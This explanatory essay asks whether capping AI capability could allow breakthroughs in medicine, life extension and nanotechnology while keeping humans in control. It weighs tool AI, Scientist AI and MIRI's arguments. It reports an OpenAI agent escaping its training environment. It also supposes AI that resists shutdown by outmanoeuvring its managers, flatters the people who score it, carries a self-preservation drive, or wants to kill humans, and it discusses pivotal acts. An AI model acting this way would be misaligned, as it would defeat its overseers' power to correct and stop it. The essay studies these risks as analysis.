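# How capable AI must be to produce major scientific breakthroughs, and whether limiting its capability keeps humans in control

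## The question and the terms it needs

A capability limit, or cap, on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule against building or using AI systems above some level of capability. Capability means how well a system performs cognitive tasks, whatever its goals. People who propose a cap expect that as AI improves, it will help to cure diseases, slow ageing or build things with molecular precision, but that at some point people may lose the power to correct it or switch it off. They want to keep AI capable enough to cure diseases but not too capable to control, and the question is whether anyone could hold it at that level.

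The heads of the leading AI companies now express both hope for what AI could achieve and worry about its growing capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but also argued that developers, including Amodei's own company, Anthropic, must slow the rate at which their models become more capable. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Human control means people's continuing power to direct, correct and shut down AI systems and to decide how their results are used.

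### Two levels and four conditions

The useful level is the lowest capability at which AI could produce a given breakthrough in an acceptable time. The dangerous level is the lowest capability at which humans could lose the power to correct or stop AI. If the useful level is lower than the dangerous level, limiting AI to a capability between them would allow the breakthrough and keep humans in control. Mateusz calls this range the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" in *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis. The essay conjectures that AI inside the zone can safely deliver the key benefits of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

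Both levels can change. The useful level depends on the breakthrough and on how long people will wait for it. Human researchers with weak AI, or none, will go on finding treatments, so for many diseases the useful level falls towards zero as the acceptable wait grows. Anyone who claims that limited AI can cure cancer should therefore say by when. The dangerous level depends on what surrounds the system. Mateusz distinguishes the model from the "joint system" that contains it. Software that lets the model use tools and take repeated steps makes the joint system more capable, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can remove some of that capability. Better monitoring may therefore raise the dangerous level without any change to the model.

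The definition of the dangerous level uses "could" because capability alone would not lead AI to take control from people. The AI would also have to be misaligned, meaning that what it pursues differs from what its developers or users intend. Mateusz presents limiting capability, instead of fixing misalignment, as a fallback for people who doubt both that researchers will learn to align arbitrarily strong AI in time and that the world will agree to pause.

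The dangerous level also doesn't cover every danger, because obedient AI can help a malicious person. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human's long essay against building uncontrollable AI, gives the example of someone who now lacks the money and the team of chemists to make a new chemical weapon. A limit that preserves human control might still leave that person better equipped to make one.

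For a capability limit to do what its supporters want, four conditions must hold:

1. The useful level lies below the dangerous level.
2. Someone can measure capability well enough to tell whether a system is above the limit.
3. Someone can enforce the limit, including on companies and countries that would gain by crossing it.
4. The slower progress is worth its cost, which includes the people who die of diseases that stronger AI would have cured sooner.

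If the useful level is higher than the dangerous level, a limit can still preserve control, but it also forbids the breakthrough. If the useful level is only slightly lower, whether a limit can allow the breakthrough and still preserve control depends on how accurately capability can be measured. Suppose the useful level is 60, the dangerous level is 70, and a test can be wrong by up to 8 points either way. A dangerous system might score as low as 62, so a cautious regulator has to fail every system that scores 62 or more. But a harmless and useful system at 60 might score 68 and fail too. The gap must be more than twice the test's largest error before a regulator can be sure of passing the useful system and stopping the dangerous one.

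Even firm supporters of limiting AI capability concede that a limit would delay scientific breakthroughs. Keep The Future Human says that without the strongest AI "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases", but argues that the wait is worth it because people can still build stronger systems later, once they know how to do so safely.

### Why capability is not one number

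The scale from 0 to 100 was a convenience, because which of two things is more capable depends on the task. A system might predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than any biologist but be unable to plan a week's work, which a competent laboratory manager does easily. The manager, though, could not work out the shape of a large protein in a lifetime. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, is close to such a system, and Mateusz cites it as a working example of AI that brings important benefits and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

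General-purpose models are uneven too, though less so. Researchers call this pattern a "jagged frontier", a term that *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) uses for uneven competence across tasks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the capabilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. Memory for facts and language came out among the strongest, action planning and instrumental reasoning among the weakest, and the order was much the same across systems. Newer models will have different scores, but the relative strengths matter here because planning is one of the abilities a system would need to escape control, and recall of the medical literature is one it needs to be useful.

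A single capability score still carries a lot of information about a general language model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one such score to each model from its results on many tests, and the scores predict those results well. The paper cites an analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two components account for most of the variation. One is roughly general capability, and the other picks out models that are strong at coding and poor at vision and mathematics.

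An index of general AI capability gives much less information about specialised systems. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes a warning from the research group Epoch AI about its own index, that narrow models may get low scores "despite being very capable within their domain". A cap based on such an index would allow AlphaFold, as most people would want, but it would also allow a system that was superhuman only at breaking into computers.

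When capability has many dimensions, the useful and dangerous levels become boundaries in a space of possible capability profiles. At least one profile must then be good enough for the breakthrough and outside the dangerous region, which replaces the requirement that the useful level lie below the dangerous one. Mateusz sketches such a profile for an AI assistant in a drug laboratory. It would have to understand the research literature, use it to guide a search among chemicals, and design tests on cells or on organoids, which are small lab-grown models of organs. It would also have to be bad at modelling human psychology, so that it could not manipulate people, and bad at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself out of the laboratory.

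This makes the condition easier to meet in theory. Whether it is easier in practice depends on how far one can raise some abilities without raising the rest, which is sharply disputed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing critic of attempts to build superintelligence, thinks that the abilities eventually rise together. According to its *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, a system that keeps getting better at medicine "will eventually get generally smarter", because it would start to infer facts about the wider world from medical facts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a workflow combines them, so a system is not safe merely because none of its individual abilities is alarming.

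### What a limit can restrict

Proposals to limit AI capability can restrict different things. The most obvious is depth of reasoning, meaning how hard the hardest problems a system can solve are. A rule that no AI may exceed the best human scientists by more than some margin would limit depth.

Others would restrict an AI's breadth. MIRI describes, without recommending it, a project in which a weak AI rewrites medical papers in a special-purpose language that can express only medical facts. Developers then train a new system on those facts alone, so that it learns nothing directly about programming, human psychology or the existence of people who might shut it off. Such a system might still develop quite deep expertise in medicine.

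A limit on autonomy restricts how much a system does without asking. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Tool AI is AI that is narrow, or that answers without pursuing goals of its own over time. Keep The Future Human classifies systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is extremely capable, but only at that game. The proposal is to allow such systems freely, to take great care with those that combine two of the properties, and never to build one that has all three to a high degree. The chapter also compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, and adds that being a tool does not by itself make a system safe.

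The idea of building powerful AI from parts that are not agents is older than today's language models. A technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested that engineers could combine problem-solvers, each superintelligent in its own domain, into highly capable systems that lack the prerequisites for strong, risky agency.

Speed and the number of copies are easy to overlook because testing a single model reveals neither. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the total research effort of AI as a function of how capable each model is and how many of them are running. On the trends of early 2025, the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running them about tenfold, which together would allow some 25 times as many copies each year at a given level of ability. Developers can also use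 additional computing power to give each copy more time to reason. A limit on depth alone would therefore permit ten million copies of a model as capable as a good postdoctoral researcher, all working around the clock. They might do a great deal for medicine, but it is much less clear that people could supervise them.

Finally, a limit can restrict the rate of improvement. The concern is recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal "speed limits" to prevent the full form of this, and opposes a halt to development. Anthropic has begun by waiting 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,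 finds this wait absurdly short. Unlike a limit on depth, a limit on rate only gives people longer to prepare before AI reaches the dangerous level. AI still gets there unless something else stops it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an international deal and openly accepts this outcome. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after years of slow and public scaling.

A working note from Forethought proposes a mix of these. Only an international project could build models that take more than a set amount of computation to train and are designed for automating AI research, chip design or catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build almost everything else. The reasoning is that automated AI research turns easily controlled systems into superintelligence faster than anything else does. One risk described in the note is that outsiders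 could take a permitted model and train the forbidden abilities into it.

### Three goals that need different amounts of experiment

"Scientific breakthroughs" covers goals with very different demands, so the useful level of AI capability has to be judged separately for each one. Forethought expects AI to speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, as in high-energy particle physics and drug development.

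New treatments belong largely to the slow group. A computer may propose the molecule, but doctors learn whether it is safe and effective by giving it to people and waiting. Suppose a treatment takes two years to devise and eight to test. An AI that halves the time needed to devise it delivers the treatment after nine years, and an AI that devises it instantly delivers it after eight. A cap that allows only the weaker AI therefore delays the treatment by one year. If the stronger AI could also shorten testing by predicting which drugs will fail in patients, the cap would cause a much longer delay. Much of the disagreement about medicine is over whether AI could do this.

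Radical life extension, meaning medicine that removes most of the rise in mortality with age, is harder to test. The most direct test is whether people who take it live longer, which takes decades to observe. Researchers could shorten the wait with a biomarker, a measurement in blood or tissue that tracks ageing, but they would first have to show that it predicts survival.

Molecular nanotechnology means machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions. Developing it requires no patients, computers can simulate part of the design work, and researchers need not wait years to learn that an experiment has failed. But nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, so experimenters would have to make many of their tools as they went. The useful level for nanotechnology depends heavily on how much of that work calculation could replace, which is an open question.

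### AI in December 2026 and four views of the limit

AI is already strong enough that none of this is remote. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also proved famous open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this result has thrown the mathematical world into disarray. The leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they release. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that one of its agents escaped from the closed environment where it was training, and that the company responded in September by pausing both the training and the testing of its strongest models. A limit would therefore have to apply to systems inside the companies as well as to the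 products they sell.

There are four main views on such a limit. Supporters of tool AI say that human scientists using limited systems can make the breakthroughs, though somewhat later. MIRI and those who agree with it say that AI able to deliver them would very probably already be too powerful to control, so few or no limits would both allow the breakthroughs and keep humans in control. OpenAI's leaders want a limit that rises in steps as developers prove that their safeguards work. Opponents of delay say that restricting AI would cause more deaths than it prevents.

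## The case that limited AI can deliver the breakthroughs

Supporters of tool AI point to systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures better than any biologist but could not take control of anything. If science consists mostly of such narrow problems, and human scientists choose them and act on the answers, then AI can be superhuman at the parts of science that matter for medicine without becoming capable enough to be dangerous.

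*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) presents the fullest version of this argument. The essay holds that people would lose surprisingly little by doing without superintelligence for now. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies.

### Where Aguirre locates the danger

Aguirre objects to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence because that combination makes people so effective. Machines have long beaten people at particular tasks without being able to replace them, and so far only humans have had all three to a high degree. AI that had them too could do a person's whole job, or run a company, on its own.

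If a system lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence, people keep some control over it. A brilliant system that only answers questions needs someone to act on the answers. A self-driving car acts alone, but only on roads. A weak general assistant may act alone in many areas, but people can notice its mistakes and correct them.

Aguirre turns this into a licensing scheme with a test for each property. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or consequential actions without much oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it handles tasks it wasn't trained for and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. By these tests, AlphaFold is strongly intelligent but not strongly autonomous or general.

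A developer could train a system with one of these properties without permission, though releasing it might require a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a stated level. For a system with two, the developer would have to register before training and pass independent audits before release. For a system with all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began. The developer would then have to guarantee a limit on the probability of failure and give good reason to believe it. When Aguirre wrote, engineers could prove such guarantees only for short programs, so this requirement amounts to a ban on systems with all three properties until someone finds a better method.

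Aguirre's scheme counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. In March 2025 Aguirre listed GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, but the leading general models of late 2026 work as agents and match experts in many fields. They probably have all three properties by Aguirre's tests, so applying the scheme now would put products that people use every day under the strictest licence.

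### The compute limits and what would fit under them

People can argue about whether a system is autonomous or general, so Aguirre adds limits on computation, which is easier to measure. No one could use more than 10²⁷ operations (FLOP) to train a model, or run a system at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until countries agreed to raise the limits. Developers would have to report to a regulator once they reached a hundredth of either limit.

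Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The training limit is some 50 times higher, and as of March 2025 no existing model had reached it. The original GPT-4 needed roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second to write at the speed of human thought, far below the operating limit. Reasoning models need much more because they work through a problem at length before they answer. Aguirre roughly estimates that OpenAI's o3 needs 10²⁰ operations per second to keep pace with a person on a set of abstract puzzles. At that efficiency, a reasoning system under the limit could think at most about as fast as a human. Better algorithms let systems do more within both limits, so Aguirre would let an international agency lower them.

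The count includes all the computation that contributes to an output. The count for a small model trained on a larger model's answers therefore includes the larger model's total. A thousand models working together on one answer share a single operating limit. This partly addresses the worry about millions of copies, though copies working separately would each have their own limit.

These limits leave science a lot of room. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, so a developer could train a biology system with five million times AlphaFold's compute and still comply. Aguirre also suggests using half the permitted compute to train a general model and the other half to make it superhuman in a few fields.

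Aguirre argues that the world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, and that giving them much better tools would speed up their work without the need for AI that could replace them. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody trained a larger one.

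This is convincing for problems that a specialist could solve with better instruments. But Aguirre does not go through the major diseases to show that they are such problems, and some may not be. If explaining Alzheimer's disease requires combining findings from more fields than any team can master, giving each specialist better tools may not be enough. AI with both breadth and depth might find the explanation, and Aguirre's scheme would allow such AI under fairly light requirements if it stayed passive. Two lines of work, one older and one newer, try to show how it could.

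### Drexler's services in place of one agent

The older design is the Oxford proposal to build powerful AI from parts that are not agents. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and called the collection "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a bounded task. One service builds new services, so the collection can grow to meet problems that nobody foresaw.

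Drexler applies the idea to curing cancer, an example writers on AI risk have used as a warning. They warn that if someone tells a superintelligent agent to cure cancer, nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody needs to hand over cancer research as one task. It consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating money, reviewing proposals, treating patients and regulating the results. AI could take on much of this piece by piece, with one system predicting how a drug binds to a protein, for example, and no single system would have the goal of ending cancer by any means available.

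Human oversight also adds less of a burden here than one might expect, because law and ethics already require people to decide on experiments in living subjects and on clinical use. Drexler argues that an AI capable of making an excellent decision can instead offer a person excellent options to choose from, with the drawbacks and risks of each. That works as long as the AI presents the options honestly and the person can understand how they differ.

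Drexler expects the components to stay on task because a component that spent computation on anything else would cost more and perform worse, so developers would discard it. This argument is strong where developers can measure performance exactly, as with a system that predicts molecular structures. It is weaker for a system that judges research proposals, because developers would have to score it by whether people approve of its judgments, and a system that flattered those people might score as high as one that judged correctly.

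Drexler's proposal limits each system's purpose but not its capability. He expects the services to reach superintelligent levels and to automate AI research. Someone who wants to cap capability because they worry about recursive self-improvement can therefore adopt the division of labour but has to reject much of the rest of the proposal. Drexler also concedes that the services could help people build dangerous agents.

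Development since 2019 has only partly followed this pattern. Drexler found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as a single task for one generic system. They have not gone that far, but *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that "AI scientists" now generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse data, and that laboratories have confirmed findings from several of them. A company that already owns a capable general model has less reason to build many narrow ones.

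### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, would accept a single broad system but try to build it without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. It has two parts, neither of which acts on the world. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given statement is true.

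The system keeps many competing theories and gives each a weight, following Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory given the data ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × (prior weight of the theory)

Longer theories get less prior weight. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. To make up the difference, it must assign the observed data about a thousand times the probability that the shorter theory does.

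The same weights help to choose experiments. The best experiment is the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, and this expected reduction is called its information gain. Suppose a drug shrinks tumours in mice, and there are two equally likely explanations: it blocks protein A, as intended, or it works in some other way. Scientists could try the drug on tumour cells edited to lack protein A. The drug should fail on those cells nine times in ten if the first theory is true, and one time in ten if the second is. They could instead repeat the mouse test at a higher dose, which is equally likely to succeed under either theory. Uncertainty between two equally likely theories is one bit. The first experiment would reduce it to about 0.47 bits on average, a gain of 0.53. The second would gain nothing, even if the tumours shrank.

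Nobody can list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train one neural network to estimate information gain and another to propose experiments. To train the estimator, the system picks a candidate experiment, picks a theory according to its weight, and generates a result that the theory predicts. The more informative an experiment is likely to be, the more often the proposing network learns to suggest it. A safety check removes dangerous or unethical proposals. People then run or simulate an experiment and add the result to the data, and the cycle repeats.

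A system that only answers questions can still influence the world, because people act on what it tells them. If developers rewarded it for accuracy over the long run, it might learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train the system on a fixed body of data, with no reward for what happens after it answers. It would keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, which removes the chance of a self-fulfilling prediction.

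Most progress since then has been theoretical. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the design, and two months later LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, naming drug discovery among the possible uses. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present the main result, a mathematical safety argument, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They define a dangerous predictor as one that would probably cause serious harm even behind a safety filter. Such a predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many answers. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce one, because few possible predictors err in this way and nothing in the training favours those that do.

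Suppose, as a simplified case, that a disaster requires 40 particular answers to understate harm, and each has an even chance of doing so. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 40 do is 1 in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If a single hidden tendency drives all 40, the probability is that of the model having the tendency. A model that learns to imitate human writing might pick up such a tendency, for example a drive to preserve itself. The design therefore requires developers to label ordinary text as something a person claimed, which the system must explain but need not believe or copy. In the 2026 paper, this labelling step is still a list of requirements without a finished algorithm.

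The proof does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built around the predictor. It also assumes a fixed dataset and no path by which the system's outputs affect its later training. A laboratory creates such a path if it runs the experiments the system suggests and then trains the system on the results. If scientists chose the experiments themselves, the outputs would have less influence on later training, but still some.

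LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) still lists medicine among the fields where Scientist AI should help researchers generate hypotheses. But the system will first check the actions of other companies' AI agents, according to Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI is a serious design for a passive scientific system, but nobody has yet shown that it can make a discovery.

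### Whether research needs an agent

The length of research projects is a good reason to doubt that passive systems are enough. Biomedical tests are slow, and each settles only part of the question, so Zitnik concludes that AI-driven discovery in biomedicine needs systems that reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. Such a system would be close to an agent. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports that some developers are already connecting AI scientists to automated laboratories that run the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment. ARIA sees potential for massive acceleration but describes only "early shoots".

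How much this matters depends on which parts of a project need sustained planning. A hypothetical project might aim to develop a pill for a disease that scars the lungs.

| Step | What AI contributes | Tool or agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a protein to block | Ranks explanations of the disease using papers and genetic data | Tool |
| Test the choice in cells | Proposes the most informative experiment | Tool |
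| Design candidate molecules | Predicts which ones will bind to the protein | Tool |
| Improve the best candidate over many rounds | Interprets each result and plans the next batch | Agent, or chemists using a tool |
| Test safety in animals | Predicts toxic effects and suggests what to measure | Tool |
| Design the patient trial | Drafts the plan and estimates how many patients it needs | Tool |
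| Run the trial | Monitors the data for side effects | Agent, or doctors and trial staff using a tool |
| Decide on approval | Summarises the evidence for the regulator | Tool |

Two of the steps, and the project as a whole, need someone to follow a plan for months and revise it as results arrive. People in drug companies do this work now. An AI agent might do it faster, especially in the rounds of chemistry, but the project can continue without one. So the objection shows that leaving out agents makes the project slower, but not that tools can't deliver the drug.

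Human supervision can also lower the capability the AI needs, by making a system that is too unreliable to work alone useful. Aguirre points out that a system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only about half the time. If a scientist checks the work after every five steps and has the system redo any block with a mistake, the system finishes after about 23 steps on average, assuming the scientist catches every mistake.

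This supervision adds little delay when experiments are slow. If cells take two weeks to grow, an hour spent choosing the next experiment hardly matters. In an automated laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments a day, spending ten minutes approving each one would take about 167 hours a day, or the full-time work of 21 scientists. A large drug company could afford to employ them, but after a month of approving nearly every experiment, they might no longer be judging each one carefully.

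A good tool is easy to turn into an agent, which is a harder problem for the tool view. Someone can ask a predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a malicious user could do this with Scientist AI. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests two partial remedies: training the system in a way that leaves it poor at long-range planning, and building systems that avoid questions about what to do. The first would also make the system less useful for planning a series of experiments.

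Bengio has since moved towards building the agent deliberately. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that companies want agents, and that the next step after a safety filter is an agentic Scientist AI. It would choose actions by asking the honest predictor how likely each is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The main danger is that a clever agent might find the rare cases where the predictor is wrong, and propose harmful actions that the predictor would pass as safe. Bengio proposes that the predictor estimate how far to trust each of its answers and reject questions on which it is unreliable.

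If this works, it answers the objection, but it also changes the proposal. Aguirre's tools are safe because they lack one of the three properties. An agentic Scientist AI could have all three, so its safety would depend on its honesty and on the mathematics behind it. The proposal would then rely on solving misalignment, which limiting capability was supposed to make unnecessary.

### AI trained only on biology

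Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI and one of the strongest opponents of advanced AI, has suggested a much stricter version of the tool idea. In a March 2023 TIME article, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. If he had complete freedom to write the law, he might allow one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet, or to the point where it began to talk or plan. He would drop even this exception if it complicated the ban.

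The exception restricts all three of Aguirre's properties. It would allow systems like AlphaFold, which learn from protein data, so the lung project could use AI to design molecules and perhaps to predict toxic effects. A system that read the medical literature and ranked explanations of the disease would probably break the rule, because it would have to learn from a great deal of human writing. Scientists would have to choose the protein themselves, and they may need help with that choice most.

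Narrow training would not prevent misuse either. Aguirre wants stricter rules for expert virology systems, even narrow and passive ones, because a person could use one to design a pathogen.

A further objection to keeping information about people out of an AI's training is that the technology people need may depend on facts about people. A system with no model of people would miss that a molecule that stops lung scarring in cells might fail as a treatment because it causes nausea and patients stop taking it. It would also miss that trials of painkillers and antidepressants rely on patients' reports, which change with what patients expect.

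A fairly good reply for medicine is that researchers can translate many human needs into biological and chemical ones, and can design the trial themselves. For example, they can ask for a molecule that patients can swallow once a day and that doesn't act on the receptors that trigger nausea. Drexler replies instead that developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge. A translation program works better if it has learned a lot about the world, and it still only translates. Bengio and colleagues likewise want Scientist AI to predict how people behave without imitating them. But these last two replies give up the protection Yudkowsky wanted, because a system with a good model of people has part of what it needs to manipulate them.

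The objection is stronger when the goal is a pivotal act, Yudkowsky's term for a single use of AI that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic one. Yudkowsky has suggested that the least hopeless attempt would use AI that works only on nanotechnology, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to reason about minds. But the people it has to stop may hide their work or fight back, and it may be impossible to design the right technology without reasoning about them. Nobody would resist a cure for lung scarring in this way, so medicine is a much better case for narrow AI.

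## The case that AI able to deliver them is already too strong to control

In the lung project, AI could remain a tool because chemists and doctors did the planning. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI think this division of labour fails on the hardest problems. They argue that an AI able to solve problems that human scientists have failed to solve must be very good at finding plans that work, and that such an AI would also be good at getting round people who tried to correct it. If they are right, any AI capable enough to solve these problems would already be capable enough to be dangerous.

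The argument appears at length in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on Alignment Difficulty* (2021), the transcript of an online debate moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo, whose job was to develop plans for governing AI. Yudkowsky tailored his replies to Ngo's doubts and asked readers not to present any one reply as his main argument.

### How solving hard problems could bring the power to resist correction

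Ngo suggested that AI might come to understand the world much better than people do and still be far worse at pursuing goals in it. GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, could do some reasoning but couldn't stay coherent over long passages. Ngo argued that humans seek power largely because evolution rewarded their ancestors for it, and that nobody has to train a scientific AI that way.

Yudkowsky replied that solving a hard problem means searching through a vast number of possible actions, very few of which lead to the desired result. The solver has to work out where the options lead and pick one that produces that result. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism, and he thinks the danger comes from the search being effective, whatever kind of system does it.

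Suppose an AI has to run the lung project for five years. If a supplier stops making a chemical, the AI has to find another supplier. If the mice turn out to be a poor model of the disease, it has to switch to something better. If it couldn't adapt, the project would soon fail. Now suppose the company's managers decide to shut the project down. To an AI that cares only about producing the drug, this is another obstacle, and the skill it used to find a new supplier might also help it change the managers' minds or keep them from learning something.

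Soares compares such a plan to a laser that has to hit a distant target through fog and mirrors. Developers want the laser to refocus and redirect itself around every obstacle except a person trying to switch it off or point it elsewhere. Engineers could perhaps build in that exception, but it conflicts with everything else that makes the plan work.

Ngo could accept all this and still ask why a system trained only on science would learn such general skills. Yudkowsky answers that training tends to find patterns that solve many problems at once, because that is easier than finding a separate solution to each. Evolution selected people for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting abilities were enough for building nuclear power plants too. He compares a scientific AI to a system that drives red cars, which could also drive a blue one even if nobody ever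 asks it to.

His claim is about the first systems that developers are likely to build, in a hurry and with methods like today's. He does not say that the abilities are inseparable. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he says, engineers could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5.

He also thinks that some kinds of intellectual work are much less dangerous than others:

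| Task | What the AI has to do | Yudkowsky's judgement in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems that a computer can check | Search among formal steps | Possibly achievable without dangerous abilities |
| Explain data it had no part in collecting | Form hypotheses about the real world | More dangerous than mathematics, maybe less than active science |
| Plan experiments | Choose actions for what they will reveal | A further step, because it requires planning |
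| Engineer nanomachines | Achieve complicated effects in the physical world | Lethally dangerous |
| Solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what its developers intend | Write AI code and model human psychology in detail | More dangerous still |

Most of medicine is in the second and third rows of the table. Bengio's Scientist AI would choose the experiment with the highest information gain, which is the kind of planning Yudkowsky has in mind. Ngo replied to Yudkowsky that an AI could have only a little of this planning ability, depending on its training. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the mechanism that produces it. He said that making one mRNA vaccine would be nearly as hard for someone in the sixteenth century as making a hundred million.

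The vaccine comparison is good, but it doesn't show that planning an experiment on cells uses the same machinery as outwitting a company's managers. A system could plan well among the few hundred things one can do to a dish of cells without knowing what a manager is. Yudkowsky accepts that such a system is possible. The argument is stronger for an AI that runs the whole five-year project, because the obstacles in that time will include people.

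### Pivotal acts and the missing weak one

Yudkowsky's other argument starts from a deadline. In 2021 he expected that, at best, a few cautious developers would have general AI to themselves for three months to two years. After that, too many others would have it, and one of them would scale it up until it destroyed the world. The cautious developers would therefore have to use their own AI to prevent this before the others had it too, which is the purpose of a pivotal act.

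His usual example is releasing self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train most AI. He doesn't propose doing this and uses the example only to show roughly how much power the task takes. He has another act in mind that he thinks would be easier to do safely, but he won't describe it in public.

He argues that an AI weak enough to be safe would be too weak for any such act. He could easily write a very safe program that prints a message telling Ngo to save the world, for example, but it would not help Ngo do it. If people could have thought of the plan themselves, they could carry it out now without the AI. Otherwise, the AI would have to understand many complicated things to find the plan, and that understanding would make it dangerous.

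One of Ngo's candidates was AI that could monitor every advanced AI project well enough for the United States and China to cooperate without each fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Another was AI that could produce arguments or demonstrations of the danger that would frighten world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought governments would never accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that if they were willing to, they could start without AI. He regarded arguments compelling enough to persuade world leaders as superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to ask of an AI whose goals one doesn't trust.

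That reply seems too quick, because a demonstration can persuade people without manipulating them, by being true and easy to check. By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for limits, after watching what their own models could do. Companies are still building stronger systems, so this falls far short of a pivotal act, but it is movement in the direction Ngo hoped for, and it happened without a superhuman persuader.

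Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. So when he says that nobody knows how to do this safely, he means that nobody knows how to meet even that standard.

### Bensinger's argument from STEM-level AI

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, set out a more formal version after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for an argument with explicit premises. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) is about "STEM-level AGI", an artificial general intelligence with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. Bensinger also suggests a more practical test: whether AI can match able humans across all the scientific work in one hard science. He expects that a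 system that passes could learn the other sciences too. He presents the argument as his own view, not MIRI's.

He dates the "invention" of such AI to the moment when a developer correctly recognises that it could build one within a year. "Early" systems are those built in the next five years. In slightly simplified form, the premises are:

1. By default, STEM-level systems that understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if they can.
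2. By default, they won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. By default, developers will scale early systems up until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, then premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early STEM-level AI will kill everyone.
5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

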